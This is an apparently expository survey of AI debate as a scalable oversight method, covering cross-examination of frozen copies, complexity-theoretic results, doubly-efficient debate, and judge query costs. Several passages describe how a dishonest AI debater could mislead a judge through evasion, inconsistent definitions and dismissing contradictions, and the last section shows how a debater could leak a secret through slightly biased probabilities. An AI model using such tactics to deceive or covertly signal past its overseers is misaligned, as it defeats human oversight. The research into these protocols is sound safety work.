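For the iceberg argument, Barnes and colleagues suggest asking whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to both the ice and the air below the waterline or only to the ice. The question would make sense whichever step the honest debater planned to attack, so it does not reveal the plan. They consider three possible outcomes and distinguish the first two by the copies' most common answer, since the copies may disagree.

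Suppose most copies answer that the phrase covers only the ice. The honest debater then accepts that the displacement of the ice goes up but disputes that the tub overflows, because an overflow would require the total displacement to rise and the quoted answer concerns only part of it. The judge only has to read one short exchange and check one inference.

If most copies include the air, the honest debater attacks the earlier claim that the iceberg sinks and displaces more water. The suggested reply is that the air escapes rather than sinking lower, so the claim cannot be about the ice and air together. A careful judge might still wonder whether the total displacement rises, and the honest debater would then have to explain why the extra ice below the waterline only replaces the lost air.

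In the remaining case, the copy declines to answer or says that neither option is right. Barnes and colleagues hope the honest debater could rephrase the question to address the copy's complaint, then quote an answer that shows the opponent being unhelpful. They are less confident here than in the other two cases, where they expect the honest debater to win reliably.

### When the copy will not commit

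A debater can escape the dilemma by refusing to answer, because refusals can be consistent. Copies that cannot communicate may have trouble agreeing on a convenient reading, but they can all decide to say nothing definite. Their answers would then neither contradict one another nor identify a false step.

Barnes and Christiano list evasion as a separate problem from ambiguity and rely on the structured format to deal with it. But a copy answers questions in free text, which gives a dishonest debater another chance to be evasive.

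Barnes and colleagues reply that nobody can win an argument without making specific claims. Suppose the honest debater asks a copy of the dishonest debater whether a claim C is true, and the copy objects that C is badly framed and not really true or false. The dishonest debater should be unable to use C later, because the honest debater can show the judge that the copy refused to endorse it. In the iceberg debate, C might be the claim that the total displacement rises. Without C, the dishonest debater cannot argue that the tub overflows because the iceberg sinks.

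This should work well when the argument requires C and the debater later states it in nearly the same words. But a debater who later relies on a claim similar to C can say the earlier question was about something else. The honest debater then has to persuade the judge that the two claims are equivalent, which takes up attention the rule was meant to save.

A refusal can also be the honest answer. A reader of the February post gave the example "Are viruses alive?" and argued that people have made progress on that question by understanding the complications and no longer insisting on a yes or no. A judge who punished every refusal would give dishonest debaters a reason to ask badly framed questions. But some questions do need an answer. The same reader pointed out that someone deciding between two actions may give up on the word "right" as too vague and still has to choose one.

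Persistent evasion is easier to recognise than a single refusal, but under the published rules the judge sees only one question and one answer per exchange. The honest debater may have rephrased the question five times and received five excuses, yet a polite objection to the wording may seem careful when read alone. Barnes and colleagues also recognised that cross-examination might give a dishonest debater new ways to delay or confuse a debate until it ended in a draw.

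### An inventor with no memory of the dispute

A debater can also change position on a fact without changing what any word means. A commenter gave an example in the forum discussion under *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), a summary of the company's safety research. In the example, an inventor has a box that supposedly produces electricity forever, and an employee has to argue against the inventor in front of their boss. The employee says perpetual motion machines are impossible, but the boss does not know the physics. The inventor plugs a device into the box, a little electricity comes out, and the boss finds this very convincing.

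Shah suggested that the employee could win by pointing out that a little electricity is poor evidence for an endless supply, or by breaking the claim of impossibility into smaller claims until the boss could test one. He also suggested cross-examining the inventor, which he described roughly as wiping the inventor's memory and asking a new question. In another context, the inventor would agree that perpetual motion machines are impossible, and the employee could show the boss that answer.

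The example works only if the inventor knows the sales pitch is false. Shah regarded a sincerely mistaken inventor as outside the scope of debate, which aims to get the best answer that the AI's own knowledge supports. The example also depends on how much the copy knows. Under the 2020 rules, a copy of the inventor taken just after the sales pitch would not know about the employee's later objections, but it would know that it was selling the box and could insist that the usual law has an exception. Shah's version therefore needs a copy from before the dispute, or at least one that cannot tell why it is being asked the question.

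The commenter objected that both debaters are the same AI in different contexts, so a copy of the employee might defend the box if someone gave it the inventor's role. Shah replied that an honest strategy gives the same answer in every context, so penalising inconsistency should favour honesty in training. The commenter answered that the developer would then be training the AI both to win for its assigned side and to keep the same position on sub-claims, and that the second goal was poorly defined. For example, it was unclear whether all sub-claims count equally and what happens when several rest on the same one.

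Part of this objection does not apply to the 2020 rules, which do not add up a consistency score. Under those rules, a contradiction matters because it persuades the judge that one side has been misleading. The judge still has to decide whether a particular contradiction matters, so much of the commenter's difficulty remains.

### Where the argument could fail

The dilemma is clearest when one question settles what X means. Barnes and colleagues hoped it would also cover worse ambiguity, though they called their argument for this "hand-wavy". They reasoned that because a copy can be asked about any part of the case, a dishonest debater has to work out the whole case at the start and stick to it, or be inconsistent somewhere.

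To pin down the phrase about the iceberg's displacement, the honest debater might need to ask about the air, the meaning of "weight", and whether displaced air counts. Separate copies could answer these questions on different assumptions, since none of them knows what the others have said. By asking one copy follow-up questions, the honest debater can build a full definition one answer at a time. This adds no work for the judge until the contradiction has to appear in the transcript. If the judge can see the contradiction only by comparing three answers, one exchange is not enough to show it.

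In an interview with Filan, Barnes gave another reason for hope, which is that the honest debater may not need to ask everything. The two debaters are copies of one model and share its internal activity, so each should know what the other plans to answer. A reader of the February post doubted this, arguing that if two copies of the same person raced to solve separate puzzles, each would concentrate on their own and know little about the other's. A commenter explained that the debaters were meant to share the model's intermediate computations as well as its learned parameters, but was fairly uncertain about the details.

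Honest debaters may also use one word in two senses. Another reader asked whether a correct argument could run into trouble because *x* stood for 2 in one place and, after someone squared it, 4 in another, but thought the context would make each meaning clear. That is probably right for a judge who sees both passages, but recursion removes context, and a dishonest questioner could quote the answer about one passage against the other. An honest debater can guard against this by labelling the two meanings separately. Chance variation between copies could also make an honest debater look evasive, and labelling would not prevent that.

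Finally, the judge has to recognise the contradiction. The answer "only the ice" does not openly conflict with "the tub overflows", and a judge who does not understand that overflowing depends on the total displacement will see two unrelated remarks. The honest debater can make the conflict the next point of dispute, but the judge must eventually grasp some version of it. In the perpetual motion discussion, the commenter asked what would happen if nobody could explain "energy" or "conservation" to the judge. Shah did not expect so large a gap between debaters and judge, given enough time and explanation, and wanted developers to keep the gap small.

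Even a judge who sees the contradiction may not know how much weight to give it. One reader of the February post predicted that a debater caught in a contradiction would immediately argue that the point was irrelevant, so a lot would depend on how judges treated small but correct objections. Barnes and colleagues thought that some dishonest strategy might defeat cross-examination, "likely involving some amount of evasion and inconsistency," but they did not describe one. A debater might, for instance, refuse to define the few terms that matter, answer every other question consistently, and dismiss any exposed contradiction as a quibble about wording.

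## Why frozen copies raise debate from PSPACE to NEXP

The ambiguity in "the iceberg" corresponds, in complexity theory, to a computation whose intermediate states are too long for the judge to read. Ordinary debate fails on such computations because a debater can keep changing the parts that the judge has not seen, which frozen copies prevent.

### Why ordinary debate stops at PSPACE

Irving and colleagues showed that ordinary debate can settle every question in PSPACE. It cannot settle questions outside PSPACE because, as Barnes and colleagues explain in a footnote, a program with about enough memory to hold the transcript can work out who would win.

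The program tries Alice's first possible statement, then Bob's first possible reply, and so on to the end of the debate, where it runs the judge's program to get a verdict. Then it goes back one move and tries the next alternative. At each level it records whether the player to move has found a winning option yet. It erases each line of play before starting the next, so it stores only one transcript and these records at a time. A debate of 1,000 bits has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible transcripts, so the search would take far too long to finish in practice, but it needs only a few thousand bits of memory, plus whatever the judge's program uses. PSPACE limits memory but not time, so it contains every question that optimal debate can settle.

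Changing how the judge reads the debate does not raise its power beyond PSPACE. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) surveys several variations. In one, coin tosses replace one of the players. In another, the players encode their moves so that a judge who tosses coins can pick the winner after reading a fixed number of bits, however long the game was. The class is still PSPACE. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues reached essentially the same class with a judge who reads a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length. Both players see every move in all these games, which is no longer true with frozen copies.

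### A computation too large to describe

Ordinary debate handles a long computation well if each intermediate state is short. Alice gives the state at the halfway point, Bob picks the faulty half, and they repeat this on that half, as in the count of primes below one billion. After 100 rounds, they have narrowed a dispute over 2¹⁰⁰ steps to a single step that the judge can check.

Barnes and colleagues consider a computation of 2ⁿ steps whose state is longer than the entire transcript. Alice is lying about the final state. She can give only a short description of each state, and many different states fit any description that short.

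In the first round, Bob can find the faulty half with one question. Everyone knows the starting state, and it leads to exactly one halfway state, B₁. Barnes and colleagues assume that the final state Alice claims can also come from only one halfway state, B₂, as it would if the computation could run backwards. Her claim is false, so B₁ and B₂ differ in at least one bit, and Bob asks for that bit of her halfway state. If her answer matches B₁, her halfway state cannot lead to the ending she claims, and Bob attacks the second half. If it matches B₂, her halfway state cannot follow from the start, and he attacks the first half. (The write-up has the two halves the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

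This stops working once the debate has moved to a stretch in the middle, because Alice has described the states at both ends only loosely. Suppose, as an artificial example, that the computation leaves a million-bit state unchanged. Alice has said that the state has an even number of ones at the start of the stretch and an odd number at the end. She must be wrong, but Bob cannot find the faulty half by asking for single bits of the halfway state. Even after 999,999 answers, the last bit could make the total even or odd, so she could still defend either half. Bob could instead ask whether the halfway total is odd, but most computations have no such summary. Barnes and colleagues conclude that a polynomial number of questions is not enough to isolate the flaw.

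### A table of fixed answers

The full history of the computation is a table with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. Nobody could write out a table with 2¹⁰⁰ rows and 2¹⁰⁰ columns, but the address of any entry takes only 200 bits. Bob can therefore ask a copy of Alice, frozen at the start of the debate, what a particular entry contains. The copy's answer cannot depend on which entry Bob is attacking. The answers that such copies would give to every possible question form a complete table, and Alice is committed to it before Bob makes his first move.

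Each entry depends on only a few entries in the row above. In a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, it depends on three: the same cell and its two neighbours. If the first row is right and every other entry follows from the row above, the table is the true history and its final answer is correct. If Alice's final answer is wrong, some entry must break the rule. The debate can then be very short:

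1. Alice states the final answer.
2. Bob gives the address of an entry that does not follow from the entries it depends on.
3. The judge asks separate copies of Alice for that entry and the few entries it depends on, with one question per copy.
4. The judge applies the rule to their answers. Bob wins if the answers break it, and otherwise Alice wins.

In the same way, Bob can challenge the first row by pointing to an entry that does not match the question, or the last row by pointing to an entry that does not match Alice's stated answer.

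A computation with four cells and three steps is small enough to check by hand. At each step, a cell's new value is the sum of its old value and the old value of the cell to its left, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. The leftmost cell never changes. The question is what cell 4 contains at the end. The correct answer is 1, but Alice says 0 and her copies answer from this table:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
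|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 1 | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| Step 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The entry in bold should be 1, because the row above has 1 in cell 2 and 0 in cell 3. It is the only entry that breaks the rule, since the wrong values in the last row follow correctly from the row above. Bob names step 2, cell 3. The judge asks one copy for that entry and two other copies for the entries it depends on, adds 1 and 0, and sees that the result is not 0. Alice loses after the judge has read three of the sixteen entries. With the same rule and 2²⁰⁰ entries, the judge would still read only three, though their addresses would be longer.

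The copies have to be separate because a single copy answering all three questions could work out which entry was under attack and change the 1 in the row above to a 0, so that the check would pass. A separate copy asked only about that cell cannot determine whether Bob is attacking it or one of the two cells below that depend on it. If the copies always answer 0 there, that cell breaks the rule instead and Bob can attack it, so Alice can move the fault before the debate but cannot remove it.

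Barnes and colleagues reach the same result with a longer argument. Their honest debater goes through the halving rounds as if the opponent had written down every state, and picks the faulty half each time. When only one step is left, the opponent faces the same dilemma as in the iceberg debate. It must either repeat the values from the table, which shows the judge a false step, or change one, which contradicts the frozen copies.

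The copies are unnecessary when a computation is short enough to write out, because Alice can commit herself by writing down the whole table. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 selective-reading protocol works this way.

### When Alice has to find a solution

So far, a program with enough time could have filled in the correct table by itself. That puts the question in EXP, the class of questions a program can answer in exponential time. NEXP also includes questions that require finding an exponentially long solution, with no rule that determines each entry.

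Consider a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points, too large to draw, described by a short program that takes any two points and reports whether a line joins them. The question is whether someone could colour every point red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Any question in NEXP can be translated into one of this kind.

If such a colouring exists, the copies of an honest Alice must all use the same one, which could be the first in alphabetical order, and each copy reports the colour of the point it is asked about. If no colouring works, every set of fixed answers gives the same colour to both ends of some line. Bob names those two points, the judge runs the short program to confirm that a line joins them, and two copies of Alice report the same colour, so Bob wins whatever colours Alice chose.

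The argument assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, because Alice has to find the colouring if there is one and Bob has to find the bad line if no colouring exists.

### When copies answer at random

Alice could try to avoid committing to a table by having each copy choose its answer by coin toss. In the four-cell example, three random answers would satisfy the rule half the time, so one check is not enough.

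Asking each question several times closes this gap. Suppose the judge puts each of the three questions to ten separate copies, and rules against Alice if any two copies answer the same question differently. For every cell, take the answer that Alice's copies are more likely to give, choosing either one if they are equally likely. These answers form a table, and if her claim is false, the table has a faulty entry for Bob to name. To survive, Alice needs all ten copies to agree on each question and the agreed answers to satisfy the rule. At least one agreed answer must then differ from the table. The chance that ten copies all give such an answer is at most 1 in 1,024 for each question, so her chance of escaping is at most

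3 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.3%.

An honest Alice always passes because her copies never disagree.

Barnes and colleagues also treat the more likely answers as the dishonest debater's table. They cover only the case where the copies favour one value of each bit, but the calculation above shows that an exact tie would not help Alice either.

Bob has to know how the copies are likely to answer to tell which entry to name, so the proof assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows. If Alice's copies instead shared a secret list of random numbers and used it to pick the same faulty table, their answers would all agree. The fault could be in any of 2²⁰⁰ places, and Bob could ask about only a tiny fraction of them.

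The write-up links to a separate document, "Complexity theory of team games without secrets", for the full proof. A reader found the document hard to parse and asked for a more formal statement in standard terms. The lack of secrets has a drawback, since Barnes and colleagues think the resulting game has no equilibrium.

### Witnesses in separate rooms

In the 1980s, theorists were already studying multi-prover proofs, in which a verifier with limited time questions two or more provers who have unlimited computing power but cannot communicate with each other. The provers are on the same side and may be lying together. MIP is the class of questions that such a verifier can settle, and Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1991 that it equals NEXP.

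Their paper builds on the idea that separated provers can do the work of an oracle with fixed answers, and credits the background to Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser and, earlier, to Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson. The verifier puts all its questions to one prover, then picks one of them at random and puts it to a second prover. The second prover sees only that question, so its possible answers form a fixed table, and it plays almost the same role as a frozen copy. If the verifier asked four questions and the first prover departed from the table on any of them, the verifier catches the mismatch at least a quarter of the time. Repeating the procedure makes it unlikely that the mismatch goes undetected.

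But nobody in a multi-prover proof has a reason to point out the faulty entry, and a verifier that checks a few of the 2²⁰⁰ entries at random would almost certainly miss a single fault. Babai and colleagues dealt with this by extending the table's true-or-false values to a polynomial defined over many more numbers. A fault in the table then shows up in many places, so a few random checks are likely to expose it. In debate, Bob finds the fault, so the judge doesn't need this encoding.

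This matters in practice when the computation relies on human judgement. The encoding requires a value for each step at inputs that are just numbers, and a person cannot say whether a contract is fair if an arbitrary number has replaced its text. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 paper on proofs with a single prover, reports the same problem when a computation consults an outside database such as the web. The argument with frozen copies avoids this problem because, if the disputed step is a question to a person, the judge can ask the person that one question and compare the answer with the table.

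The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists a related open problem, which is whether cross-examination could be added to prover-estimator debate. In this newer protocol, one debater breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true.

### Players who forget, and whether NEXP is the limit

Game theorists say that a player has imperfect recall if the player must act without remembering everything that happened earlier. Questioning separate copies of Alice is like questioning one Alice who forgets each question as soon as she has answered it. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, studied games of this kind. Two players with unlimited computing power argue "yes" and "no" before a referee with limited time, who controls what each of them sees. Feigenbaum's survey gives the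 results:

| What the players know | What the referee can settle |
|---|---|
| Both see every move | PSPACE |
| Both miss some moves but remember everything they see | EXP |
| The "yes" player forgets and the "no" player does not | NEXP |
| The "no" player forgets and the "yes" player does not | coNEXP |

The class coNEXP contains the complements of NEXP problems, so a "no" answer has an exponentially long proof. When both players forget, the known upper and lower bounds nearly match.

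If the rules allow questions only to copies of the "yes" side, NEXP is an upper bound as well as a lower one. This is easy to see when Alice has a fixed table, because a nondeterministic program can guess the whole table and try every line of play open to Bob in exponential time. The 1995 theorem also covers players who choose their strategies at random and in secret. That case is harder because writing down such a random choice in full could take doubly exponential space.

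Under the 2020 rules, however, each debater may question copies of the other. Such a debate can settle questions in NEXP by binding the "yes" side to a table, and questions in coNEXP by binding the "no" side. The class of problems it can settle could be exactly NEXP only if NEXP and coNEXP were the same, which theorists doubt, so "from PSPACE to NEXP" is best read as "from PSPACE to at least NEXP." Barnes and colleagues claim only that debate can solve problems in NEXP. Theorists also generally believe that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, but this is a conjecture that the argument about copies does not prove.

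*Constraint Logic*, a general framework for the complexity of games, shows the same jump when players form teams. It assigns PSPACE to two-player games of limited length, and NEXP to such games between teams with hidden information. A partner who has missed part of the game can serve the same purpose as a player who has forgotten it, so the 2020 researchers could use partners in another room instead of frozen copies.

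### Ranking proposals by complexity class

In July 2020, researchers used complexity classes to rank other proposals for training AI systems under human supervision. They modelled the person as a polynomial-time program and assumed that the AI was perfectly optimal for its training objective. The rank was the hardest class of questions on which the person could then trust the AI's answers:

| Class | Proposal |
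|---|---|
| P | Imitation: the model copies what a person does |
| PSPACE | Ordinary debate; recursive reward modelling, where people evaluate a model with help from other models trained the same way |
| EXP | Market making: one model predicts what a person will conclude, and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Versions of amplification and market making that use pointers |

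R contains every question that some program can eventually answer, with no limit on time or memory. Pointers let a person refer to an object that is too large to read in full, and inspect small parts of it. In amplification, a person answers questions with help from copies of a model, and the model learns to imitate the assisted person.

All the ranks are lower bounds, so a proposal may rank low only because nobody has found a better proof. For example, the first version of the ranking put amplification without pointers in PSPACE, and within a week another proof moved it up to EXP.

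The ranking started an argument about whether a high rank was desirable. One commenter reasoned that, in practice, nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, including a proposal's optimal model if it would solve such problems. Because the existing safety arguments are about the optimal model, the commenter concluded that they do not show that the models people can build are safe.

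Another commenter replied that P stands for what a person can do, and that it is much less plausible that no machine can solve problems beyond a person. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, while people have fixed limits. A person can solve a logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, even though the general problem is NP-complete (among the hardest in NP), but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P. The researcher who made the ranking saw the proofs as something like analogies. He agreed that an argument about optimal models may not carry over to real ones, but thought the remedy was to find guarantees that also hold for imperfect models.

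The commenter who defended the analogy still found some proofs more informative than others. The PSPACE proof for debate relies on narrowing a disagreement, which is also why people expect debate to reward honesty in practice. Many of the other proofs have the person simulate a Turing machine, and nobody expects the real systems to work that way. The proof for frozen copies mixes the two. Nobody will train a debater to recite 2²⁰⁰ cells of a computer's memory, but both the proof and the practical rule depend on getting an answer from a copy that does not know which claim is under attack.

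## Cross-examination with computationally limited debaters

The proof that frozen copies raise debate to NEXP assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. The honest side's winning strategy may then be one that no real system could carry out, such as searching through every possible solution. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues looked for rules under which the honest strategy takes a feasible amount of computation, in work published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. They call their version doubly-efficient debate because both the honest debater and the judge have limited time.

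The main example is a language model that drafts a law or a contract. A single phrase can matter a great deal, but no developer can pay lawyers to read a whole contract every time the model needs feedback. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same research, gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office in New York but drafted some of its laws. A few phrases in those laws gave him powers that legislators did not notice when they voted. The hope is that an equally skilled opponent would find such phrases and show them to the judge.

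### An affordable honest strategy

The task is a computation of T steps, some of which are questions for people, such as whether a clause is fair. The debaters may use human judgement as often as they like, but they do so by predicting what a person would answer. Only the judge asks real people, so the human effort needed for training depends only on the judge's questions. After training, the developer would run the debate without people and trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

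Alice argues that the answer is "yes" and Bob that it is "no". The rules have to satisfy two conditions:

- If the answer is "yes", an honest Alice wins with a probability above one half, whatever Bob does.
- If the answer is "no", an honest Bob keeps Alice's chance of winning below one half, whatever she does.

The honest strategy must run in polynomial time, while the dishonest opponent may use unlimited computation. This formalizes the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the main results, the honest strategy needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem without having to convince a judge.

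### Checking one step of a written transcript

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that using separate copies of a debater makes lying harder because the copies' answers must be consistent. But neither of their two main protocols with cross-examination checks for inconsistent answers. The simpler one uses no copies and relies only on letting the judge read part of the transcript, which their definition of cross-examination also allows.

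Their Theorem 5.1 covers debate without cross-examination, in which the debaters keep halving the computation until one step is left. The judge reads about log T memory states, each S bits long. In Theorem 5.3, with cross-examination, the judge reads only the bits that matter for one disputed step. If the step is a question to a person, these are the *l* bits of the question, and finding each of them takes about log T bits. Leaving out constant factors, the costs are:

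| | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 5.1, no cross-examination | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Theorem 5.3, cross-examination | T log T | *l* log T | Constant |

For a computation with about a million steps, a million bits of memory and 1,000-bit questions, log T is 20. The judge's work falls from about 20 million units to 20,000.

The protocol behind Theorem 5.3 has three steps:

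1. Alice writes out the whole computation, one bit for each step.
2. Bob names a step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier bits it depends on.
3. The judge reads those bits and checks the step, asking a person one question if the step calls for human judgement. Alice wins if the step is correct, and otherwise Bob wins.

In the proof, if the answer is "yes", Alice writes the true transcript, and any step Bob names will pass. If the answer is "no", a transcript that ends in "yes" must contain an error. Bob runs the computation himself and names the first bit where Alice's transcript differs from his. Everything before that bit is correct, so the bit cannot follow from the earlier ones, and the judge rejects it. Each debater runs the computation once. The proof does not cover a dishonest Bob who names the wrong earlier bits, which could make a correct step look faulty. The judge would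 need some way to check Bob's list of earlier bits.

The same protocol works when Alice has to propose a solution, such as a research plan. She first writes the plan and a justification, and the computation is then the procedure for checking them. The time limit applies to the debate but not to finding the plan.

The judge looks for a step that breaks the rules of the computation. This differs from exposing a contradiction, because Alice may never have given two conflicting answers about that step.

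The theorem also assumes that the bits the judge reads contain everything needed to assess the step. This is often untrue of arguments in ordinary language, because writing an argument down does not fix what a phrase like "the iceberg" means. Frozen copies could still be useful in such cases, but the theorem does not cover them.

### Judgements on which people disagree

Because people often give different answers to the same question, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a human judgement as a random draw, as if the judge had picked a person at random and asked them. Alice must show that the computation would output "yes" at least two thirds of the time.

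Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and raters may disagree about which flaws are clear. At each such step, the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice reports the probability that a person would answer "yes", for example 75% for "this study has a clear flaw".
2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another.
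3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the copies give 0.70 and 0.55, the sum is 1.25 and the result is 0.25.
4. Alice records "yes" if the result is no higher than her reported probability. Here 0.25 is below 0.75, so she records that the study is flawed.
5. Bob may accept this and go on to the next step, or abort the debate and dispute Alice's probability.

If Bob aborts, the judge asks many people the question and compares the share who answer "yes" with Alice's figure. Alice wins if the two are close enough. If Bob never aborts, the judge accepts the last bit of Alice's transcript without asking anyone.

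The joint coin flip stops either side from choosing the outcome. If Alice drew the number alone, she could honestly report 75% and then always record whichever answer helped her. If both debaters drew numbers but one saw the other's first, that debater could pick a number that produced the total it wanted. The copies answer separately, so neither can do this. As long as one of the two numbers is random, the result is random, even if the other side always gives 0.55.

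Alice's probabilities will never be exactly right, and small errors could add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore requires a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the final answer can change when the individual judgements change a little. Write O for the way people really answer and O′ for any slightly different way. The computation is K-Lipschitz if

change in the probability of a final "yes" < K × largest change in the probability of "yes" on any one question.

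Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain the condition by comparing two statistics of a group's yes-or-no answers. A few wrong answers hardly change the average, but each one flips the parity, which is whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. With 1,000 people and a 0.1% chance of error on each answer, the average moves by at most about 0.1 percentage points, while the parity is wrong about 43% of the time. They argue that it makes little sense to ask people for such a fragile statistic.

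### How large a constant can be

In this protocol, the number of questions to people grows with K² and does not depend on the length of the computation. For a fixed K it is therefore a constant, but it can be a very large one. The protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up, and the judge settles a disputed step with 192*d*² log 100 samples. For K = 1, with natural logarithms as the proof requires, this is

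192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

The judge needs so many samples because it has to detect very small errors. Alice loses if her figure differs from the sample by 1/(4d) or more, which is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. For K = 10, the judge would need about two billion samples.

A judge could instead run the computation directly and ask one person at each step that needs human judgement. This takes at most T answers, so with these constants the protocol saves human effort only when a computation requires more than about 20 million human judgements. A review of the caffeine literature would require far fewer.

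The theorem also guarantees the honest debater only a 60% chance of winning. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that chance, but reaching 99% would require about 130 debates.

The proof overestimates how many samples the judge needs. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound on sampling error, gives the same reliability with about 3.3 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalized the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The Lean version uses different constants, which they advise readers to trust if in doubt.

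The Lean version replaces the joint coin flip with an outside source of random numbers. If the developer can supply trusted random numbers, which is easy on a computer, the debaters don't need to question copies. According to its documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the formal proof counts only the questions about human judgement, not other computing time. The Lean version's Lipschitz condition is slightly weaker because it has to hold only for the question under debate, not for every possible question, which makes the theorem a little stronger.

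### What the debaters and the judge must be able to do

These theorems apply to work that a person could check step by step, given enough time, but an AI system may reach an answer by steps that no person can assess. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a reply based on the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that an ordinary computer can simulate any physical computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. According to this reply, human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, so a version of the AI's reasoning in steps that people can judge should be at most polynomially longer.

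That may still be much too long. If the human version needed the cube of the number of steps, a thousand steps would become a billion. The debaters could try to expand only the disputed steps, but they may both know that some step is wrong without knowing which one.

The honest debater also has to predict human judgement accurately. For K = 1 and a computation of a million steps, the prescribed strategy estimates each probability from about 80 million simulated answers. A language model might produce the estimate directly, but its error would have to be just as small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a less accurate predictor would be enough.

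The theorems also do not correct for systematic errors by human raters. The judge treats the typical human response as the right one, so a debater can win with a false claim that most raters believe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list these errors as future work in their conference slides.

*How to Avoid Debate* raises a more basic doubt that the two models may differ in ability and may both be untruthful. Unequal ability is less of a problem for Theorem 5.3, in which an honest debater beats an opponent with unlimited computing power if it can run the computation once. Truthfulness is a harder problem, because the theorems show that an honest strategy wins but not that training will find it.

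The alternative in *How to Avoid Debate* is to question a single AI system and spot-check its claims about human judgement. This works if the final answer would stay the same even if a small share of the judgements were wrong. If 1% of them can be wrong without changing the answer, the most efficient version needs on the order of 100 checks. The method fails when the computation depends on every judgement being right, because a spot check will probably miss a single false claim. In a debate with fixed judgements, Bob can find that claim and point to it. A second debater is therefore most valuable when one wrong judgement can change the result.

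### How few bits the judge has to read

In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked how little of a debate the judge can read and still decide correctly. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge needs to read in the worst case. The count includes bits of both the question and what the debaters wrote, but the definition doesn't limit how much the debaters write.

For a problem that a circuit of logic gates can solve, the answer is at most

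log₂(number of gates) + 3.

This gives the 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates, and a billion gates would take only 33. As in Theorem 5.3, Alice writes everything down and Bob names one faulty step. But here everyone knows how the circuit is wired, so Bob cannot misstate which earlier values that step depends on.

The other method moves through the circuit one gate at a time, starting from the output. Suppose Alice claims that the output is 0 and the last gate is an AND gate. At least one of the gate's inputs must then be 0, and she points to one she claims is 0. If that input comes from an OR gate whose correct output is 1, Bob points to an input of the OR gate that is 1. They continue until they reach a bit of the original question, which the judge looks up. The judge reads one bit per layer and one at the end. For a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 layers, that is 1,001 bits,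 compared with 23 when Alice writes everything down.

If the answer depends on every one of the *n* bits in the question, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, which is about 20 for a million-bit question. A judge who reads *k* bits one after another, choosing each location based on the bits already read, can reach fewer than 2ᵏ different locations, and all *n* locations must be reachable. Allowing the judge to toss coins lowers the minimum by at most three bits.

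The main theorem extends this to every problem that ordinary debate can settle. The problems decidable with a number of bits proportional to log *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomially long advice string that may depend on the length of the question but not on its content.

To show that PSPACE/poly is included, Brown-Cohen and colleagues add a final stage to an ordinary debate. Alice writes out every gate in the calculation of the judge's program, which would normally read the whole transcript, and Bob points to a single error. The judge then checks only that gate. For the other direction, they note that a judge who reads so few bits can reach only polynomially many locations. The debaters can skip any round that the judge never looks at, which makes the debate short enough for PSPACE. The advice can hold a table of what the judge does next after each possible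 answer.

This theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The circuit result requires much less, since Alice and Bob only have to evaluate the circuit. But for a hard problem in PSPACE, the debaters first have to play the original debate perfectly, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. The honest debater may need to search an enormous tree of possible arguments so that the judge can read just 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could still read so few bits if the debaters had limited computing power, or if the judge had to consult people. The 23 bits are also values on the wires of a known circuit, whereas a disputed contract clause is much longer and the person judging it has to understand it.

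### A correct verdict that leaks something else

Even if the verdict is right, the debater may have used the debate for another purpose. Holland and colleagues examine this possibility in the 2023 protocol for uncertain judgements. In their example, a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, Alice can prove that it is while choosing evidence that hints that neglected maintenance is the cause, though nobody asked her to establish the cause.

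A simpler case shows how correct answers can carry extra information. A program searches a long list for any marked entry by checking entries at random. One half of the list contains three times as many marked entries as the other. The program always returns a correct entry, but 75% of the time it comes from the half with more marked entries. The answer is therefore evidence of which half has more. A program could also send a message by searching one half more often, and its answers would still be correct.

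In the debate protocol, Alice has a secret with two possible values. For one value she adds a small amount, Δ, to every probability she reports, and for the other she subtracts it. Holland and colleagues prove that this bias hardly affects the verdict if Δ is below 1/(16d). For K = 1 the limit is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. If an unbiased run of the computation would end in "yes" two thirds of the time, Alice still wins about 65% to 68% of debates against an honest Bob.

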